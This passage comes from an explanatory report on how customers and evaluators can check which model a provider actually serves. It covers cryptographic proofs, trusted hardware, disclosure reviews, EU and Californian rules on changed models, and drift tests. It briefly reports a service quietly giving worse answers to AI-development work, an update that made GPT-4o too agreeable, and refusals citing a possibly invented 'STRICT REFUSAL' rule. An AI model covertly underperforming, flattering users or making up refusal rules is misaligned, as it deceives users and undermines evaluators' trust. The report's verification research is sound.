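| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | about 9 s for 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB | 17 s |

Older estimates made proofs look even less practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite 803 seconds for zkLLM to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model, and an extrapolation of 18 days for a 2,000-token answer, which assumes that each pass proves a single token. But Solberg reports that Sable takes 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM per parameter and token, and this ratio holds only if one zkLLM pass covered about 2,000 tokens. In that case, proving the answer would have taken about 13 minutes.

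FlashProve's nine-second figure is an average over a batch of 24 requests. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that it proves about 111 tokens a second in such a batch but only 17 with one request at a time. FlashProve is this fast partly because the model uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token.

Generating the proofs still takes much more computation than running the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve uses about 72 to 94 times as much processor time as running the model normally. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own serving software, and Solberg estimates the cost at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request.

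A provider could use less processor time by proving only a random sample of its answers. If each proof took as much processor time as FlashProve's, proving one answer in 1,000 would raise the provider's total by about 7 to 9%. A provider that secretly swapped 1% of its answers would have a 5% chance of passing 300 checks. This works only if the provider has already sent the answers when it learns which ones the customer wants to check.

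### Which model does the proof describe?

The proof systems in the table need exact whole-number arithmetic, so they prove the computation of an integer version of the model, which is itself a variant. On one text collection, Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the 16-bit model on the most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions. Sable's integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on a general-knowledge test and a mathematics test.

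For its tests, FlashProve converted another company's 4-bit copy of Llama 4 Maverick to integers. On two sets of text, the converted model's most likely token differed from that of Meta's 16-bit release at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. Safety results for the 16-bit release might not apply exactly to the version in the proof, so someone would need to evaluate that version too.

A FlashProve proof also covers less than a customer might expect. Solberg points out that by default it checks only one token, the most likely continuation. An optional setting checks every token in a stored reply, but with a looser rule than requiring the most likely token each time. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and it would accept a reply that the provider had cut short. Sable checks every token, as well as the random sampling and the decision to stop. Solberg developed Sable and has an interest in the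 comparison, but also credits FlashProve with smaller proofs and with hiding the weights.

The software could contain mistakes. Anthropic used the proof checker Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol is secure and to build a slow reference verifier. The verifier used in practice agreed with it on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. The program that generates the proofs has no formal checks. A bug in it should not make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but it could reveal information about the weights.

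Song's alternative, FlashProve-Next, leaves the provider's normal serving software in place and proves a random sample of the calculations, allowing for rounding. If a share $\sigma$ of the work is wrong, the chance of catching it with $k$ samples is

$$1 - (1-\sigma)^k$$

If half the work were wrong, a cheating provider would pass a 105-sample check about once in $4 \times 10^{31}$ attempts. Song makes passing this unlikely because a provider could generate many proofs privately and publish only one that passes. But the default settings still allow a provider to skip just under half of the work without breaking the guarantee. Lowering that limit from 50% to 10% takes about 6.6 times as many samples per proof.

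The design is much less mature than FlashProve. Song's main test used a model with 0.6 billion parameters and still took 450 seconds. Song also says the mathematical argument that the newest version hides the weights is unfinished.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can report what software they are running, a process called attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the server starts, the hardware hashes each program before running it and signs the list of hashes. The customer verifies the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved software. If the approved software also hashes the weights as it loads them, the report can identify the exact model.

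Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes research on such servers, done with the security company Pattern Labs. The main aims are to protect users' data and Anthropic's weights, but the same kind of report could show customers which model is running.

Attestation adds little computation because the chip runs the model normally, without building a proof, but the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Song points out that this means trusting its secret keys, firmware and defences against attackers who infer secrets from signals such as timing. Song also notes that the method ties a service to particular chips.

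Physical access is another weakness. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company blog post, quotes an NVIDIA document that excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protection its H100 processors offer. That exclusion may be acceptable when the threat is an outside hacker, but it is a bigger gap when the suspect is the provider, because the provider may have the servers in its own building.

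The report also covers only the software on the attested server. Another machine could receive the customer's request first and send it elsewhere. The customer therefore needs an encrypted connection that ends inside the attested server, and someone has to inspect the approved software to confirm that it doesn't forward requests to another model.

### Who needs the weights?

| Scheme | What a pass supports | What the checker needs | Extra computing |
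|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | The model chose these tokens | Weights, and the seed above temperature 0 | One replay per checked answer |
| Activation-DiFR, TOPLOC | The model processed this text | Weights and a fingerprint | One replay per checked answer |
| Sable | An integer version wrote the whole answer | Proof and commitment | 41–50 times the answer |
| FlashProve | An integer version would choose the checked token | Proof and commitment | 72–94 times the answer |
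| Trusted hardware | The server ran the approved software | Signed report and trust in the chip maker | Little |

For an open-weight model, replay is the obvious choice because anyone with enough computing power can do it. Customers of a closed model can't, because they don't have the weights and usually don't have the hidden system prompt or the seed either. The developer could use replay internally to catch faults like the ones that affected Claude in 2025, or give the weights to an outside auditor who checks on customers' behalf.

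Sable doesn't solve this problem for closed models. Its checker doesn't need the weights, but each proof reveals a little about them, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose them. FlashProve hides the weights, so a closed provider could use it in principle. The tests Anthropic published used an open-weight model with at most 1,024 tokens per request, too few for most work by AI agents.

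From a commitment alone, a customer can learn only that some fixed set of weights exists. It becomes more useful if an evaluator requests proofs while testing the model and publishes the commitment with the results. Customers can then check that their own proofs use the same commitment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, lists this among the uses Anthropic proposes, saying that evaluators could confirm they are testing the model the public gets.

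Commitments can also run out. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to create one that covers about 16 million requests. Because the system adds randomness to hide the weights, a new commitment to the same model would look different from the old one. Unless the provider proved that both contain the same weights, customers could not tell a renewal from a new model.

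## What must be recorded, and when does a changed model need testing again?

An evaluation report should identify the weights, settings and safeguards that the evaluator tested. Otherwise, a hash or cryptographic proof of the model now in service is of little use, because there is nothing to compare it with. Most developers' safety reports give only a product name. Laws and voluntary codes call for a new assessment after some changes to a model, but they rarely define how large a change has to be.

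### What providers disclose

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 review, checked public documents from seven developers and six hosting companies for a chain of custody, meaning a documented link between the model in a safety evaluation and the model that answers users. To pass, a provider had to name the exact version it evaluated, show users which version was answering, and explain which changes lead to new tests or narrow its earlier safety claims. None of the 13 met all three requirements.

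The review also reports four small probes of live systems:

- Some answers steered users away from a risky request without refusing it, so an evaluator who counted only refusals would have missed the safeguard.
- DeepSeek V3 behaved differently at different endpoints.
- A single deployment behaved differently in different languages.
- Answers to repeated prompts varied over 30 days, even with settings meant to keep them the same.

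The probes could not establish why the behaviour varied. The DeepSeek endpoints may have used different weights, numerical precision or filters. The name was also ambiguous. *ContextEcho* (2026) notes that Together AI's "DeepSeek-V3" endpoint had served a later release, V3-0324, since March 2025. The differences between languages may already have been present in the evaluated model, and server load alone can change answers over time.

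*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a similar study of nine developers and seven hosting companies, found plenty of safety testing but almost no way to connect the results to a live service. Seven of the nine developers published numerical safety results. Only Anthropic named a fixed version that customers could request, and it received only partial credit because some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots. No developer gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one in the report. One person did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence, so individual scores are open to dispute, but the count of zero out of nine for outside confirmation is unlikely to change much.

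Published test results cannot always be matched to the model version customers use. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers request dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card does not identify which dated version produced the results. Undated names can be worse because the model behind them can change. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months.

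A dated version can also cover many server configurations. Each OpenAI answer used to come with a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration that produced it. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 of these codes over two months by sending the same prompt from the same account. Each of the four dated versions they tested returned between 37 and 163 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 19% of a version's answers.

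New hardware or serving software could also produce a new code, so this does not show that OpenAI changed the weights. The codes still helped identify which version an undated name referred to. The name "gpt-4o" shared 121 codes with the August 2024 version and none with the other two dated versions of GPT-4o, which fits OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated, and its newer interface omits it.

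Some hosting companies disclose more. Together AI publishes the numerical precision of its models, and Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall argue that an evaluator who records this hash can later verify that the served model is bit-for-bit identical. This claim is slightly too strong, because the evaluator still has to trust Replicate to run the files that match the hash. Replicate's use of hashes does show that a fixed, precise identifier is practical for a commercial service.

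Contracts can also hinder checking. Six of the nine developers had terms that restricted benchmarking or could plausibly be read as restricting it. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith tests done for research or oversight.

### What reporting guidance asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. For each test, a developer must at least state which version of the model it tested, whether that version was identical to the one it released, and whether the safeguards were complete or reduced. A developer that tested only other versions earns full credit by estimating how their capabilities differ from the released model's.

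STREAM's sample answer describes an invented "Apex 2.7-pre", a near-final version without safeguards, and "Apex 2.7-post", which is identical to the public release. Each has a date and a time to the second. This much detail would have prevented the confusion over which checkpoint OpenAI tested for o1. But a timestamp is useful only to someone with the developer's internal records. STREAM does not require an identifier that customers can request or a hash of the weights, and it does not set rules for when to test again.

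*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Together, the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria counted at least partly, and eight of those fully. None met the other seven, which include a full account of how the evaluators drew out the model's abilities. For any single test, Gemini's report at least partly met no more than five of the 19 applicable criteria, and Claude's no more than 11 of 23.

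The o3 report shows why the version of the test needs recording too. OpenAI used a multiple-choice form of a virology test with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so a reader of the report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder form that required selecting every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.

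Reed and colleagues examined only three reports, all published before STREAM existed, so their findings are a poor guide to current practice. They chose those reports for their unusual detail, so reports from other companies at the time probably contained less.

In its May 2026 guidance, which covers the served system more broadly, OpenAI asks outside evaluators to describe the model, its reasoning setting, tools, scaffold and safeguards, as well as the budget and the claim the test is meant to support. The glossary defines a configuration as the exact system and conditions tested, "beyond the model name". However, the list does not include a dated snapshot, a hash or the numerical precision, and the guidance gives no rule for when a result stops applying. An evaluator could follow it completely and still leave readers unsure which checkpoint produced the score.

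### How the law treats a changed model

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can enforce these duties with fines from 2 August 2026.

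The Act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes legally responsible for the result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations if that model has systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ otherwise. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

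Very few fine-tunes will come close to this threshold. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on another 10 million tokens would take roughly 0.00007% as much computation, while reaching the threshold would take about 5 trillion tokens. Removing a model's refusals by abliteration needs hardly any training. The threshold may be a reasonable way to spare small companies paperwork, but it is almost useless for judging whether a variant is still safe.

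The EU guidelines treat a model as the same model from the start of its main pretraining run through all later updates by its original developer. Two of its checkpoints therefore count as one model, even if an evaluator would treat them as different instances. The developer must keep its documentation up to date and continue to assess the risks, but an update does not automatically require it to start over.

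The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives more detail on retesting. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act. Signatories agree to carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and again after certain later developments, such as a "material" change in its capabilities, though the Code does not put a number on "material". They also agree to run lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout the model's life. They choose and justify these points themselves, and can define them by time, training computation, stage of development or the tools the model can use.

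Under the Code, a company doing a full assessment need not repeat earlier parts that are "still appropriate". According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory can also skip independent outside evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, based partly on comparable benchmark scores. Those scores are weak evidence of similar safety, because two variants can score the same but refuse very different requests. The Code also calls for signatories to keep detailed safety records for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, so a regulator should be able to reconstruct a decision long after the model is gone.

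California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, is also binding. It applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model of this size or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Ristea and Mavroudis summarize this as a duty to disclose and justify any substantial modification. But the law does not define "substantially modified" and leaves large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial.

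### Can old results be carried forward?

Developers argue that a small late change doesn't justify repeating every test. Full evaluations take weeks of expert work, and a company that had to repeat them after every update might delay useful fixes, including safety fixes. OpenAI relied on this reasoning for GPT-5.5 when it said the checkpoints outside testers used differed only slightly from the released model.

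Some evidence supports this view, since accuracy changed little across Heineman and colleagues' late checkpoints and in Kübler and colleagues' 8-bit Llama model. But developers rarely publish a measurement of the particular change they are asking others to accept, so outsiders usually cannot check the judgment that a model is "slightly different".

Critics answer that small changes can alter safety behaviour much more than they alter general ability. Fraser and colleagues' results with everyday fine-tuning support this. A commercial example came in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o too agreeable. Ristea and Mavroudis report that OpenAI traced this to training that gave too much weight to users' immediate approval, and reversed the update within four days. The model's name never changed, so researchers who had tested it days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied.

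Much of this evidence is compatible because the two sides often measure different things. A model's knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, while its refusals and manner depend heavily on the last stages of training and on the system prompt. A score for biology knowledge is therefore more reasonable to carry forward to a changed model than a refusal rate. But capabilities can also change between checkpoints. AISI found that a later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no earlier model had solved.

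Changes outside the weights also matter. At launch, Claude Fable 5's system card disclosed that the service would quietly give worse answers if a classifier detected work on developing advanced language models. After public criticism, Anthropic began visibly switching these requests to Claude Opus 4.8, as it already did with some others. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that a company could make such hidden changes without retraining the model and apply them to only a few users. Comparing weights would not reveal them, and neither would most general tests.

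*The name is not the model* compares two routes to a model, both of which reported the same version string. On one route, about a tenth of the refusals cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was absent from the logged system prompt. None of the refusals on the other route did. The model may have invented the rule, or the service may have added a hidden instruction, and a customer cannot tell which.

### Matching the test to the change

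A developer does not have to choose between repeating everything and repeating nothing. Abraham and Bucknall propose three levels of response:

| What changed | Response |
|---|---|
| Capability or refusal scores moved past a set limit, or a new dangerous ability appeared | Full re-evaluation |
| Answers to a large fixed set of prompts drifted past a set limit | Updated documentation |
| The company changed a component, such as the system prompt, a filter or routing | Public log entry within a fixed time |

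Someone still has to choose the limits, and a company could tune its model to stay within them on the known prompts while its behavior changed on others. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the prompts or keeping some private, which would make this harder but not impossible. Some component changes may also need more than a log entry. For example, removing a biology filter should lead to new safety tests at once.

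Sorting changes in this way requires a cheap first test. *RADE* (2026) proposes running each new version on a fixed set of requests and on a fresh set. For each request $x$, the evaluator records the type of outcome, such as an answer, a refusal or a referral to a person. If $g_t(x)$ is the old version's outcome and $g_{t+1}(x)$ the new one's, the drift is the share of requests on which they differ:

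$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Suppose the old version refuses 300 of 1,000 requests. The new one answers 20 of those but refuses 20 that the old one answered. The refusal rate is still 30%, while $D$ is 4%. The evaluator now has 40 requests to read, and the 20 new answers may include a dangerous one. The change could equally be an improvement, so a high $D$ is a reason to examine the new version but doesn't mean it has failed.

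Random sampling can also change outcomes, so the evaluator should first run the old version twice. If those two runs differ on 3% of requests, a drift of 4% between the old and new versions is weak evidence that the model's behavior changed. The statistic misses changes within a category, such as an answer that becomes more dangerous, so the evaluator has to score the content separately.

A quick test with too few requests can miss important changes. With 440 unsafe requests, the number Fraser and colleagues used, separate runs of two versions would reliably detect a rise in compliance from 10% to about 16%, but not to 12%. A developer who reports that a quick test "found no change" should also report the smallest change the test could reliably detect.

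tairc, in *Version Drift*, suggests giving each published result a status. It might be current for a named snapshot, provisional for a successor until someone runs a focused test, or expired because the endpoint has closed. This would cost little and would stop readers from applying an old score to a new model by default.

None of these schemes fits a model that keeps learning while people use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that training and deployment then become one continuous process. The weights that the evaluator tested could be out of date within hours, so a developer would have to monitor the model constantly or limit how much it could change between tests.

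### Could embedded assessors check the checkpoint?

Outsiders cannot see a company's deployment records, but some assessors now work inside the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

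An assessor could quickly settle whether the live servers are running the evaluated model if they had the hash of the evaluated weights, the deployment records showing which files each server loaded, and permission to publish whether the two match. They would need to repeat the check because the servers could later load different files.

The main published terms cover access, scope and publication, but do not by themselves guarantee any of this. METR's broad access at Anthropic makes such a check plausible. At OpenAI it would depend on whether a group's agreed scope includes deployment records. Confirming a match would reveal almost nothing about how a model works, so confidentiality is a weak reason to refuse. A company that wanted more trust in its safety results could easily add the check to these agreements.

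### A record for one evaluated instance

Some research teams already keep good records. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which trained variants of DeepSeek-V4, writes a manifest at each of five stages: two rounds of training, conversion of the weights to a standard format, deployment and benchmarking. One copy goes into a central registry and another stays with the files, so anyone who receives the weights can trace where they came from. *ContextEcho* shows what an outside evaluator can record for hosted models, listing the exact identifier, provider and collection dates for each one. When Together AI's DeepSeek endpoint closed before a repeat test, the team knew from this record which checkpoint to look for and found it through OpenRouter, although the new service may have run it with different settings.

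The table below combines these ideas with tairc's list of what an evaluation should record. In the example, an outside evaluator has tested a company's model, Heron 2, on biology questions shortly before its release. The company, the model and all the values are invented.

| Item | Entry | How to check it later |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | heron-2-2026-11-03, a fixed version | Compare with the label on new answers, which only the provider vouches for |
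| Weights | SHA-256 of the signed file list: 7c1e…b940 | Recalculate the hash, or ask an embedded assessor to |
| Lineage | Heron 2 base, final safety training completed 1 November | Developer's signed training manifest |
| Precision and software | 8-bit weights, named serving engine and version, processor type | Deployment manifest |
| Instructions and tools | Hash of the system prompt; web search off | Developer's copy of the prompt |
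| Settings | Temperature 1.0, high reasoning effort, limit of 32,000 tokens | Saved requests |
| Safeguards and routing | Refusal training included; biology filter version 14 off; no fallback model | Deployment manifest and saved answers |
| Test | Version 2.1, all 500 questions, five answers each; hash of the scoring code | Rerun the scoring on the saved answers |
| Dates | 4 to 6 November 2026 | Timestamps on the saved answers |
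| Behavioural sample | First tokens from 50 replies to each of five border inputs | Send the same inputs again |
| Difference from release | Same weights; the public service has the filter on | Compare the two deployment manifests |
| Retest if | The weights, precision, system prompt, tools or reasoning setting change | Provider's change log |

The public service has its biology filter on, so it is a different instance with the same weights and needs its own record. Suppose the developer replaces the filter with version 15 in February and changes nothing else. The November score still describes what the weights can do without a filter. The refusal rate the evaluator measured on the public service no longer applies, so someone has to measure it again.

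Now suppose the developer compresses the weights to four bits to save money but keeps the same identifier. The hash would change even though the label on each answer stayed the same. If the developer won't share the new hash, an outside auditor can resend the five border inputs. A clear shift in the answers would justify rerunning the biology test. If the answers match, the model may still have changed in a way too small to show up on those inputs.
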